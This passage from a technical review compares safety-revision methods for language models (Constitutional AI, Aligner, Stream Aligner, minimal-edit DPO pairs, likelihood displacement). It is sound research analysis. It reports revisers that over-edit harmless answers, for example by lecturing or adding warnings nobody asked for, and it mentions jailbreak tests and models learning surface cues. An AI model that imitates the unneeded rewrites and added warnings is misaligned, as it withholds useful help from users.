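Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models, which learn how to rate answers from human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, and helpfulness scores fell. The researchers advise taking the scores "with a grain of salt", because they become less reliable at higher values. In the samples they read, the first revision had usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made only minor improvements.

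The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because an answer to a harmful request, such as how to break into a network, can score higher by helping with it. We therefore can't tell from a lower score whether a revision cut only dangerous advice or good advice as well.

The researchers also asked for revisions directly, without a critique. Critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made little difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally more harmless than its drafts. It may have relied more on a general idea of a safe answer than on the particular fault the critique described. A general idea is enough to write a replacement answer, but a minimal edit requires identifying the fault correctly.

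Using more principles didn't significantly change the harmlessness scores. This is unsurprising because many of the 16 principles were similar and dealt with harm in general. The researchers expected a larger set to produce more varied revisions, but they did not measure the variety.

Crowd workers judged the model trained on revisions to be less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. Revisions can therefore work as training targets. The team did not train a comparison model on safe answers written from scratch, so the results don't show whether revising a draft works better.

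### A separate model that copies and corrects

Ji and colleagues designed Aligner, their 2024 corrector, to keep more of the draft. It receives the draft along with the prompt. Copying a good passage lowers its loss when the training corrections keep such passages, so the training data determine how much it learns to copy.

The researchers collected 50,000 triples of question, draft and correction. People, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B wrote the corrections, and drafts that already met the researchers' principles stayed unchanged. The researchers prompted the two language models to "make as few modifications as possible" and not to write a new answer.

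The example in that prompt doesn't follow the prompt's own instruction. In the example, a user who has been embarrassed in public asks how to embarrass the other person in return. The draft's first sentence says that the best revenge is to stop dwelling on it, and the second suggests ways to humiliate and annoy the person. The example's correction rewrites both sentences and has a Jaccard overlap of 0.15 with the draft. Deleting the second sentence would have removed the harmful suggestions and left an overlap of 0.40. The example therefore showed the models a nearly complete rewrite as the right response.

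Aligner's warm-up, which trained the corrector to copy drafts unchanged, improved final helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The benefit peaked between 10,000 and 50,000 copying examples, though Ji and colleagues say the best amount is hard to determine. They did not report whether the warm-up made the finished corrector copy more, which would be direct evidence that it teaches the corrector to make fewer changes.

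The Aligner paper compares corrected answers with the original drafts, using GPT-4 and human annotators as judges. It reports a net win rate, which is wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, including ties. A rate of +20 could mean 60 percent wins and 40 percent losses, or 20 percent wins and 80 percent ties.

The 7-billion-parameter Aligner had an average net win rate of +23.8 for harmlessness and +21.9 for helpfulness across 11 drafting models and two sets of safety prompts. The paper's abstract gives a much higher helpfulness figure, 68.9 percent, but that comes from tests of empathy and dialogue summaries. Results varied widely between drafting models. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the BeaverTails prompts and the second is for HarmfulQA.

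| Drafting model | Harmlessness, net win rate | Helpfulness, net win rate | Average answer length, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +47.0, +70.7 | +34.9, +38.2 | 66.9 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 | +25.8, +28.0 | +18.6, +16.3 | 79.8 → 128.4 |
| Claude 2 | +30.3, +42.1 | +58.4, +69.4 | 26.5 → 89.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +2.4, +4.1 | +5.2, −6.6 | 285.8 → 210.4 |

Alpaca, which had no safety training, gained the most in harmlessness. Llama 2 70B Chat was already cautious, and correction barely improved its harmlessness and lowered its helpfulness on one of the two sets.

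The edit distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in average length, so Aligner must have added more than twice as much text as the drafts contained. The Alpaca answers kept the same average length, which could mean light editing or complete replacement. But a net win rate of +70.7 requires at least 71 percent wins, and an unchanged answer should tie with its draft, so Aligner presumably changed at least that share of the HarmfulQA answers.

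Published examples range from near-copies to reversals. When a user demanded a social security number, the draft refused, and Aligner kept most of the refusal while adding advice on protecting personal information. When a parent complained that a daughter had watched videos without permission, Alpaca advised taking away her tablet. Aligner advised against that and recommended an open conversation. Alpaca's advice was not unsafe, so the revision changed more than safety required. When GPT-4 declined in one sentence to recommend brothels in Tokyo, Aligner wrote a paragraph that included a warning about sex with minors, though the user had not mentioned minors.

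Ji and colleagues also prompted models to revise their own answers in the style of Constitutional AI, without training. Aligner did better than self-revision on harmlessness for three of the four models they tested. For GPT-4, the net win rate was +26.9 with Aligner and +9.7 with self-revision. For Llama 2 13B Chat, self-revision did better, at +27.4 against Aligner's +19.5.

Ji and colleagues measured edit distance only in a side experiment. They found a pattern in Aligner's internal activity that distinguishes correcting from copying, then strengthened or weakened it while the model wrote. The edit distance, divided by the length of the draft, rose almost linearly as they strengthened the pattern. At the weakest setting Aligner copied the draft, and at the strongest it changed the draft far more than usual. Developers could use this method to vary the size of a correction while keeping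 the drafts and the corrector the same. Scoring the harm and the lost content at each setting would directly test whether smaller corrections are better, but they did not report those scores.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

In *Stream Aligner*, the corrector handles each sentence as soon as the drafting model has written it, and the drafting model continues from the corrected version. If $q$ is the question, $p$ the answer so far, $y^1$ the new sentence and $y^2$ its correction, the loss is

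$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathcal{A}_\theta(y^2\mid y^1,\,q+p)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}_\theta$ is the corrector and $q+p$ is the question followed by the answer so far.

When a pipeline corrects an answer one sentence at a time, a single early correction can lead to a completely different answer because it changes what the drafting model writes next. The corrector also can't return to earlier sentences, so it is poorly suited to fixing harm that comes from the emphasis of the whole answer.

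The rule for the training data was "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good," so revisions could do more than remove harm. In both published safety examples, the sentence being corrected was a refusal. In one, a user asks about running someone over as in a video game, and the draft says it would be inappropriate to encourage this. The corrected sentence instead recommends professional help for violent impulses. That may be a better answer, but the original sentence contained nothing harmful.

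The results depend heavily on the number of correction rounds. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector and drafts from Llama 2 70B Chat, the net win rate for harmlessness was negative at six of the first seven points measured, falling as low as −32.7. The abstract reports the round 7 figures, which were +36.0 for harmlessness and +41.2 for helpfulness. By round 10 these had fallen to +22.2 and +9.9. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation and the later fall in helpfulness to wordy answers. Results this uneven are weak evidence that sentence-level correction makes answers safer. As with Aligner, the researchers measured edit distance only while steering the corrector, in this case on math problems.

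### Safe answers relabeled as corrections

Campbell and colleagues, at IBM Research and the University of California, Santa Cruz, published their modular corrector in September 2026. It consists of small add-ons to the drafting model. One of them, the router, identifies which of six kinds of harm an answer contains, such as profanity, social bias or violence, and activates a corrector trained for that kind. The add-ons can reuse the drafting model's stored computations, which saves time in long conversations.

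The researchers built their training triples, in which the "correction" is a separate safe answer to the same prompt, from three public datasets:

- BeaverTails has several answers to each prompt, so they paired every unsafe answer with every safe one.
- SafeRLHF has two answers to each prompt, and they kept the prompts where one was safe and the other unsafe.
- HarmfulQA has a safe and an unsafe conversation for each question, and they took the first reply from each.

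The BeaverTails pairs give a corrector no reason to keep any part of a draft. Suppose a prompt has three unsafe answers and two safe ones, which makes six triples. Each unsafe answer appears once with each safe answer, so knowing which draft came in doesn't help to predict the correction. In general, if a prompt $x$ has $s$ safe answers, then for each of them

$$\hat p(y_c\mid y_o,x)=\frac{1}{s}=\hat p(y_c\mid x),$$

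where $\hat p$ is the frequency in the paired data, $y_o$ the draft and $y_c$ the correction. A corrector can therefore reach the lowest possible loss on these pairs while ignoring the draft. It would learn to answer the prompt safely, which is useful, but it would not learn where the draft went wrong or which parts to keep.

The other two datasets offer slightly more, because two answers to one question may share facts or phrases, but the safe answers weren't written to preserve the good parts of the unsafe ones. The instructions also tell the corrector to return an empty message if the draft is harmless, so it isn't trained to copy good drafts. It might keep some ability to edit from its general-purpose base model, but this training does little to encourage the use of that ability.

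Campbell and colleagues tested the correctors by asking two other language models whether the corrected answer was better than the harmful draft. Most win rates were high, but the same Granite models did about as well without the correction training. On SafeRLHF, one judge gave the 2-billion-parameter Granite model without that training a higher win rate than the main trained system for all six kinds of harm. Even a generic refusal would often beat a harmful draft. The researchers acknowledge that judging a single kind of harm may miss whether the answer is relevant to the prompt.

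### Recent tests of self-revision

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 revised answers, then used DPO on 5,000 pairs of fresh answers ranked by GPT-4o. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent, a relative drop of about 41 percent. Helpfulness, measured on a general conversation test, fell by 9.8 percent, from 6.05 to 5.46. These scores describe the model after both stages, so they don't isolate the effect of the revisions.

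The trained model also showed signs of collapse, ending some answers by repeating polite closing sentences. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate and exaggerate. Fine-tuning on revised answers also teaches the model any flaws the reviser introduced, and a free rewrite gives the reviser more room to introduce them. Zhang suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but one small model trained on noisy data is weak evidence for that. Cleaning the revisions before training might have prevented the problem.

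In one of Zhang's examples, the revision removes good content. A user asks which bank robbers in history were most effective at getting away with it, and the draft starts a list with John Dillinger. According to the critique, the answer has "no offensive content", but the question is objectionable because it seems to express admiration for criminals. The revised answer is a lecture on the seriousness of crime. A more restrained revision could have kept the history and added a sentence about the victims, if the principle required any change.

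Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including one reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from self-criticism. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticized its answers and revised them, without fine-tuning.

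The two models based on Llama improved most, and the reasoning model eliminated harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but edited too little, adding only warnings and leaving the harmful content in place, even though the revision prompt had told it to refuse harmful questions.

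Some critiques also flagged harmless answers, which the models then changed unnecessarily. The researchers prevented this by listing the kinds of harm explicitly and telling the model to recommend refusal only "if necessary". Because they tested only harmful prompts, their results don't show how often a model would make a good answer worse in ordinary use.

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, August 2026) replaced the general principles with articles of French criminal law. A model first sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes, such as fraud, discrimination or disclosure of confidential information. The model under test then criticizes its answer against the relevant articles and revises it once. For comparison, the researchers ran four rounds of Constitutional AI on the same 1,000 adversarial prompts. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

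| Model | Draft | After four Constitutional AI rounds | After one Statutory AI round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

One revision against a relevant standard did better than four against randomly chosen ones, in less than half the time. This fits the idea that a reviser needs to know which harm to remove. However, the two methods also used different revision prompts, so the legal articles may explain only part of the improvement. The Statutory AI prompt was stricter, forbidding anything that could encourage harm even in fiction, and it specified an empathetic tone.

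The judges decided whether each revision was harmful and also gave it a pass or fail mark, which was meant to take usefulness into account. The mark put harm first but could also penalize an evasive or irrelevant answer, and judges were to ignore minor differences in wording or completeness. For every model, method and judge, the share that passed and the share judged harmful add up to exactly 100 percent, so the pass mark added nothing to the harm results. A revision that dropped most of a draft's good content could therefore still pass.

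### How much of the draft survives?

None of these studies measured how much text the pipeline changed in normal use, or how much of the draft's acceptable meaning it kept.

| Study | Who revises | Edit size | Closest check on lost content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | The drafting model | Not measured | Helpfulness score |
| Ji and colleagues | A separate corrector | Only while steering the corrector | Helpfulness compared with the draft |
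| *Stream Aligner* | A separate corrector, by sentence | Only while steering the corrector | Helpfulness compared with the draft |
| Campbell and colleagues | Add-ons to the drafting model | Not measured | None |
| Zhang | The drafting model | Not measured | Conversation score of the trained model |
| Chacón Menke and Tan | The drafting model | Not measured | None |
| Delage and colleagues | The drafting model | Not measured | Pass mark that could penalize evasive answers |

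Helpfulness does not measure how much of a draft's meaning a revision preserves, because a fresh answer can be very helpful without keeping anything from the draft, and a faithful edit of a weak draft can be unhelpful. These studies show that revised answers are often less harmful than the drafts. They do not show whether small or large revisions are safer, or whether a model learns more from a revised draft than from a safe answer written from scratch.

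The gap is more serious because most of the safety tests used prompts intended to provoke harm, where many drafts needed replacing. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of models correcting their own answers, reports the share of wrong answers that revision makes right and the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Both rates would help here.

Suppose a safety reviser repairs 90 percent of bad drafts and spoils 10 percent of good ones. If 900 of 1,000 drafts are bad, it repairs 810 and spoils 10. If only 100 are bad, it repairs 90 and spoils 90. The reviser therefore looks excellent on provocative prompts, where most drafts are bad, but produces no net improvement on ordinary ones.

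Other researchers already keep this kind of record. *CriticGEC* (2026), a system for correcting Chinese grammar, samples several critiques of a correction and has a model carry out each one. A program then breaks the results into character edits and applies only those that more than half of the critiques support. *TRACE* (2026), a safety method, alters a model's internal concepts while the model writes, instead of editing the finished text. It reports changes at about 63 percent of the tokens in harmful responses and 11 percent in safe ones, where nothing needed fixing.

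A one-word change can reverse an answer's meaning while adding almost nothing to the edit count, so Park recommends checking each rewrite for the particular failure that remains instead of relying on average closeness and toxicity.

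## Do small differences between bad and good answers teach a model more?

A model learns most clearly from a preference pair when the two answers differ mainly in the quality the developer cares about. Correcting a draft is one way to make such pairs, and in several experiments models learned more from pairs made this way than from pairs of separately written answers. The experiments do not show that models learn best from the smallest corrections, and most measured general quality or correctness instead of safety.

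### What a model can learn from a pair

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a typical safety pair as one in which the worse answer is harmful and the better one is a refusal. Suppose the worse answer is the hiring draft from the first section. The refusal drops the advice about mothers and childcare, but it also differs in length, tone and opening words, and it offers no help. The label shows only which answer is better, so a model can lower the loss by exaggerating any of these differences, for example by opening more answers with "I cannot". Working out which part of an answer earned it the better label is known as the credit assignment problem.

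Random differences between the two answers in a pair tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but recurring ones do not, such as refusals usually being shorter than the answers they replace. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore argue that the two answers should differ in as few irrelevant ways as possible. If the better answer is the claim-level edit, both answers are single sentences of practical advice of about the same length, and they differ mainly in the insult, the stereotype and the question the owner should ask.

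A correction also protects good content. The draft includes a sound tip to raise the subject early. If the better answer is a refusal, the tip appears only in the worse answer, and training makes it less likely. If the better answer is a correction that keeps the tip, training pushes the tip's likelihood up through one answer and down through the other, and the two effects largely cancel.

### Where the signal starts

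For words at the start that both answers share, the offsetting is exact. DPO's loss depends on $g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)$, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the correction $y_w$ than that of the draft $y_l$. Let $\rho_\theta(v\mid c)$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of token $v$ after the text $c$, and let the two answers share their first $k$ tokens, $s_1,\dots,s_k$. Then

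$$g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big[\rho_\theta(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})-\rho_\theta(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})\big]+\sum_{t>k}\rho_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t>k}\rho_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t}).$$

Every term in the first sum is zero. Here is how this works for a short pair, counting each word as one token:

| Position | Correction | Draft | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
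| 1–5 | Start each interview by asking | Start each interview by asking | Exactly zero |
| 6 | everyone | mothers | Compares two words after the same text |
| 7 | about | about | Zero only if training changes "about" equally after "everyone" and "mothers" |
| 8 | availability | childcare | Compares two words after different texts |

The sixth word gives the cleanest comparison. A model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. "Everyone" and "mothers" follow the same text, so the total is the same for both and cancels when their probabilities are compared. The comparison then depends only on the difference between their scores, and training directly raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount.

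The first sum is zero whatever the model's weights are, so it contributes nothing to the weight updates during training. The opening can still become more or less probable, because the same weights produce every word. Side effects like this can even lower the probability of the correction, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier.

In DPO, the opening text that both answers share cancels out of the loss, whether it is good or bad. If the reviser overlooks a harmful claim there, DPO neither encourages nor discourages it directly, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answer reinforces it. Almost all of a long answer cancels when the edit is in the last sentence, but when the edit is in the first sentence, the rest cancels only approximately. Two unrelated answers usually diverge within a few words, which spreads the training signal over everything that follows.

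### Revised answers against unrelated ones

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the argument in 2024 using a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama 3 8B answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, revised the answers. The researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher, "minimally improve a student's answer" and copy everything that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that were badly formatted or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs of original and revised answers.

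In their published example, the draft says that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris. The revision corrects this to three, but also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on the pair may learn to add such remarks as well as to correct errors.

The researchers built three other sets of pairs from the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama 3. The second used answers from various other models, and most of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama 3. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer from scratch, and the researchers marked it as better than Llama 3's answer. This third set is the closest comparison to the revisions because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer in both.

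They also introduced a family of losses called anchored preference optimization (APO), because DPO controls only the gap between the two answers. One member, APO-zero, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}(\theta)=-\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

DPO always pushes the better answer up and the worse one down with equal strength. In APO-zero, each push has its own strength, proportional to $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ with $z=\beta g_\theta$ for that answer, and it fades as that answer's probability moves away from its starting value. If $\beta g_\theta$ has fallen to −1 for the correction and −3 for the draft, the strengths are 0.197 and 0.045, so the push up on the correction is more than four times the push down on the draft. Near the start of training, the two strengths are almost equal, and APO-zero behaves much like DPO. APO-zero therefore makes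 the correction's probability less likely to fall, but doesn't rule it out.

Another member, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the worse one more. It suits pairs whose better answer is still worse than what the model usually writes.

The researchers tested performance on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama 3 scored 41.45 percent on the June 2024 questions and 40.5 percent on the August 2024 ones. Each cell below gives the percentage-point gain on the June questions, then the August questions, at the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training.

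| Pairs | Jaccard overlap | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Fine-tuning on the better answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55, 5.05 | 7.65, 5.95 | −1.05, −1.20 | 0.65, 2.70 |
| Two answers by Llama 3 | 39% | 4.00, 5.20 | 4.65, 5.35 | 3.65, 4.25 | 0.65, 4.20 |
| Draft and new GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 | −6.50, 1.65 | 2.45, 5.05 |
| Answers by other models | 18% | 1.10, 4.30 | 0.80, 4.65 | 2.70, 4.80 | −1.95, 2.85 |

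With APO-zero, training on the revisions raised the June score by 7.65 points, while training on GPT-4 Turbo's new answers lowered it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the small contrast is a major driver of performance. The comparison partly supports them, since a strong model's answers lowered the score when the pairs differed in many ways at once. But a revision also stays closer to what Llama 3 would write itself, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from the small difference within the pair or from the familiar style of the better answer.

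The 7.65-point gain is fragile too. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by test score inflates every figure in the table, and the average gain over all 18 was only 2.93 points. More than half of the 7.65 points came from trivia questions, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by almost five points. On the August questions, the revisions beat ordinary pairs of Llama 3's own answers by 0.60 points. With DPO, the ordinary pairs did better on both sets of questions.

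The last column is relevant to how developers should use corrections. When the model learned only from the better answers, it learned more from GPT-4 Turbo's new answers than from the revisions. (The June figures for fine-tuning on revisions and on Llama 3's own answers are identical, including their averages, which may be a copying error, but the August figures show the same pattern.) The revised text was apparently no better as a target by itself, but it had an advantage when the loss also used the draft.

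### One edit at a time

CH-Wang and colleagues removed the difference in strength between models by having Llama 3.1 8B revise its own answers. Annotators read long answers to questions about news articles, reviews, encyclopedia pages and research papers. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and ticked reasons such as wordiness or factual error. This took only 9 percent longer than choosing between two answers. The model then revised each answer in a chain of steps, each of which was meant to change one passage. If an edit-distance check found a step that changed several places, the researchers regenerated the chain.

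They trained models on several kinds of pairs made from this material. Four people compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and GPT-4 did the same for 138. The results are Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Training data | Examples | Elo, people | Elo, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final revisions only, by fine-tuning | 277 | 1377 | 1353 |
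| Two separate answers, one preferred | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Draft and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Draft and final revision | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighboring versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighboring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

By the Elo formula, people should prefer the highest-scoring model to the one trained on separate answers about 73 percent of the time. They should prefer it to the model trained on full revisions only 53 percent of the time, and the difference between these two models' scores was not statistically significant.

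The fairest test of whether small edits help is to compare full revisions with sampled neighboring versions, since both have the same number of pairs. People rated the small edits 8 points higher and GPT-4 rated them 15 points lower, so the size of the change made no clear difference. The first-edit pairs were just as small as the other single-edit pairs but scored much lower, by 167 points in GPT-4's ratings. They always corrected the first disliked passage in an answer, whereas the sampled pairs corrected passages throughout, so the variety of the edits seems to have mattered more than their small size.

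The advantage over separate answers is much larger, but small contrasts may not be the only reason for it. The revisions used people's written comments on specific faults, while the ordinary pairs used only their overall choice. The training also differed. Models trained on revised pairs started from the version fine-tuned on the final revisions, and the researchers used validation to choose the loss for each kind of pair, which led to APO-down for the revised pairs and DPO for the ordinary ones.

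When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on the single-edit pairs, training sometimes ended in "catastrophic degeneration". Other researchers have linked failures on similar pairs to likelihood displacement. A clear contrast between two answers is therefore not enough if the loss function is poorly suited to such pairs.

### Putting weight on particular words

If a pair reveals which words changed, a developer can also tell the training method to treat those words differently. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, did this with a reward model that scores every token. They propose that people or language models make the edits, and in their experiment Claude 2 edited the worse answer from each existing pair. An answer's reward is the average of its token rewards. If both answers have $T$ tokens and the unchanged tokens earn the same reward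 in each, the difference reduces to

$$R(y_w)-R(y_l)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U}\big(r_t^{w}-r_t^{l}\big),$$

where $U$ is the set of changed positions and $r_t$ the reward for the token at position $t$. Unlike the cancellation in DPO, this covers unchanged words anywhere in the answer, but only by assumption. A reward model that reads the preceding text can score the same word differently after an edit.

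Xu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. It won 51.6 percent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, while a model trained in the standard way won 46.5 percent. A model trained on the edited data with an ordinary reward for the whole answer won 51.2 percent, so almost all of the improvement came from the data. A Claude model also judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for Claude's style.

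*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to rewrite wrong solutions to questions with checkable answers, changing as little as possible. The reward model gives a low probability to each word it would replace, and that low probability becomes a penalty. The other words in a wrong solution get a reward of zero. The model being trained also learns to imitate the rewritten solution, with extra weight on the words that changed.

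Their 13-billion-parameter model averaged 68.6 percent accuracy on question answering and 44.3 percent on math, compared with 66.4 and 30.1 percent for DPO. Removing the word-level rewards lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three of four tests and raised it slightly on the other. Removing the imitation step lowered accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 58 to 7 percent. The corrected solutions were therefore essential, but the evidence that assigning precise blame to individual words helps is weak.

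In *PAFT* (2026), Yang, Cai and colleagues took the opposite approach. They fine-tuned code models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, giving extra weight to the words that stayed the same. One bug in their tests needs only `break` changed to `continue`, so that a loop skips one item instead of stopping. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the surrounding code and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check.

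Doubling the weight on unchanged code raised the share of bugs that DeepSeek-Coder fixed on the first attempt from 8.3 to 10.1 percent and cut the average edit distance of successful repairs from 111 to 81 characters. With a weight of four, the model copied more and repaired less, and the success rate dropped to 8.2 percent. Asking the untrained model for a minimal change did not reliably shrink its edits. The median distance fell from 113 to 104.5 characters, but the average rose from 143 to 149.

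The two weightings suit different tasks. The repair model receives the faulty program and must learn what to leave unchanged, much like the corrector in *Aligner*. The model in Chen and colleagues' study answers from scratch, so it gains more from focusing on its own errors. A developer might therefore emphasize the unchanged words when training a safety reviser and the changed words when training the model that writes the draft. Neither study tested safety, which lacks software's test suites for checking whether a small repair was enough.

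### Is it the contrast or the better answer?

A correction changes two things at once. It makes the pair more similar, and it usually supplies a better answer than the model would have written. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the better answer matters most. Let $p_w(y\mid x)$ and $p_l(y\mid x)$ be how often answer $y$ appears as the better and the worse answer to prompt $x$. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

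$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training favors answers that are more common among the better answers than among the worse ones. If every answer is equally common in both groups, the model has nothing to learn. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, varying the quality of the worse answers while keeping the better ones fixed made little difference. Improving the better answers while keeping the worse ones fixed helped consistently, as did improving both while keeping the gap between them constant.

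Their derivation assumes that the two answers are drawn independently, but a correction depends on its draft. The formula therefore ignores which correction belongs to which draft, the information that makes edited pairs attractive. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results also suggest that the quality of the preferred answer isn't all that matters. GPT-4 Turbo's new answers were better targets than its revisions for plain fine-tuning, but they gave worse results under both DPO and APO-zero.

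*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how large the gap in quality between paired answers should be. A language model scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used DPO on pairs with different gaps. Gaps of 2 or 3 worked best, with average benchmark results 1.29 points higher than for gaps of 1 and 5.42 points higher than for gaps of 4 or more. A small gap in quality doesn't imply similar wording, since two unrelated answers may be equally good.

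He and colleagues also found that training suffers when the source of an answer predicts whether it is labeled better or worse. Pairing the model's own answers with other models' answers gave an average score of 29.4 when either could be the preferred one. When the outside answer was always preferred, the score fell to 15.9, slightly below that of the model before this training. They suspect that the model learned shortcuts and that training suppressed its own way of writing. In pairs made by an outside reviser, the outside answer is also always preferred, although it keeps some of the model's wording. This is another reason for the reviser to leave harmless text alone.

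### Evidence from safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct safety evidence in *More is Less*, although they did not test edits. They used DPO to train six models on pairs of answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts, then tried to elicit harmful answers with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The safest models were trained on pairs of their own answers, ranked by a reward model. The least safe were trained on pairs in which an outside answer, such as one from GPT-4o, was preferred to their own.

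With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, yet jailbreaks kept working. A simple classifier could tell the better answers from the worse ones almost perfectly, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned surface cues instead of safety. The credit assignment argument predicts this failure. A developer who watched only the loss would have mistaken it for success. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem either, because in a separate comparison on general-purpose prompts, the choice of answer sources hardly affected benchmark scores.

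When researchers trained a model on pairs that ranked the original dataset's preferred answers above the model's own, jailbreaks succeeded 51 percent of the time. They could not find which difference between the two sides was responsible. Matching average lengths reduced the rate only to 49 percent, matching relevance to the prompt gave 53 percent, and stripping out formatting marks raised it to 60 percent. Removing suspected differences one at a time may therefore miss the one that matters. Revising a draft instead holds many features fixed at once, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

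*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* does that without editing. It samples several answers from the model being trained, then uses a safe and helpful one as the better answer and the most harmful one as the worse. The two share a style but differ greatly in harm. The method must skip any prompt for which the model produces no safe answer, whereas a reviser could still correct an unsafe one. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) deals with models that reason before they answer. DPO on the whole output can obscure an unsafe passage in the reasoning when the final answer is safe, so the paper's method trains on the reasoning and the answer as separate segments.

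Making the paired answers more similar did not always make Wang and colleagues' models safer. Jailbreaks succeeded least often after training on pairs that were moderately easy for the classifier to tell apart. The researchers suspect that when the classifier could hardly separate the two sides, the answers differed too little in safety for the model to learn from. The word-level edit of the hiring advice has this weakness. Both answers tell the owner to question mothers, so the pair can teach the model about the word "silly" but not about the questioning.

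## When does training on near-identical answers make a model less safe?

Training on near-identical answers can make a model less safe when its internal representations of the two answers are almost the same. DPO may then lower the probability of both, and the lost probability can shift to a harmful third answer. In the clearest demonstration, Llama 3 8B was trained only to refuse unsafe requests, but afterwards it refused less than half as many as before. Most of the pairs in that experiment were two refusals, not a draft and its correction, so the result only partly predicts the effect of minimal edits.

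### How both answers can become less probable

In likelihood displacement, DPO's loss falls even though the better answer becomes less probable. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a dangerous request: refusal A, refusal B, which is worded slightly differently, and a harmful answer. A developer uses DPO, with $\beta=0.1$, to train the model to prefer A to B. The numbers in this example are invented.

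| | Before training | Intended result | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (preferred) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Refusal B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| A's probability divided by B's | 3.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two results have the same loss, but in the last column the model gives the harmful answer more than half the time.

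A simplified example, in which each answer is a single token, shows how training could lead to this. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and it stores a vector for every token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Refusal A has the vector (2, 1), refusal B has (2, 0) and the harmful answer has (−2, 3). The first entry might represent refusing, which both refusals share, and the second something incidental, such as tone.

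To widen the gap, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of A's vector minus B's. This difference is (0, 1), because A and B have the same entry for refusing and it cancels out. A move of 1.1 in that direction raises A's score by 1.1, leaves B's unchanged and raises the harmful answer's by 3.3. Multiplying the starting probabilities by the exponentials of these changes, about 3, 1 and 27, gives 2.1, 0.2 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total, 5, gives the last column.

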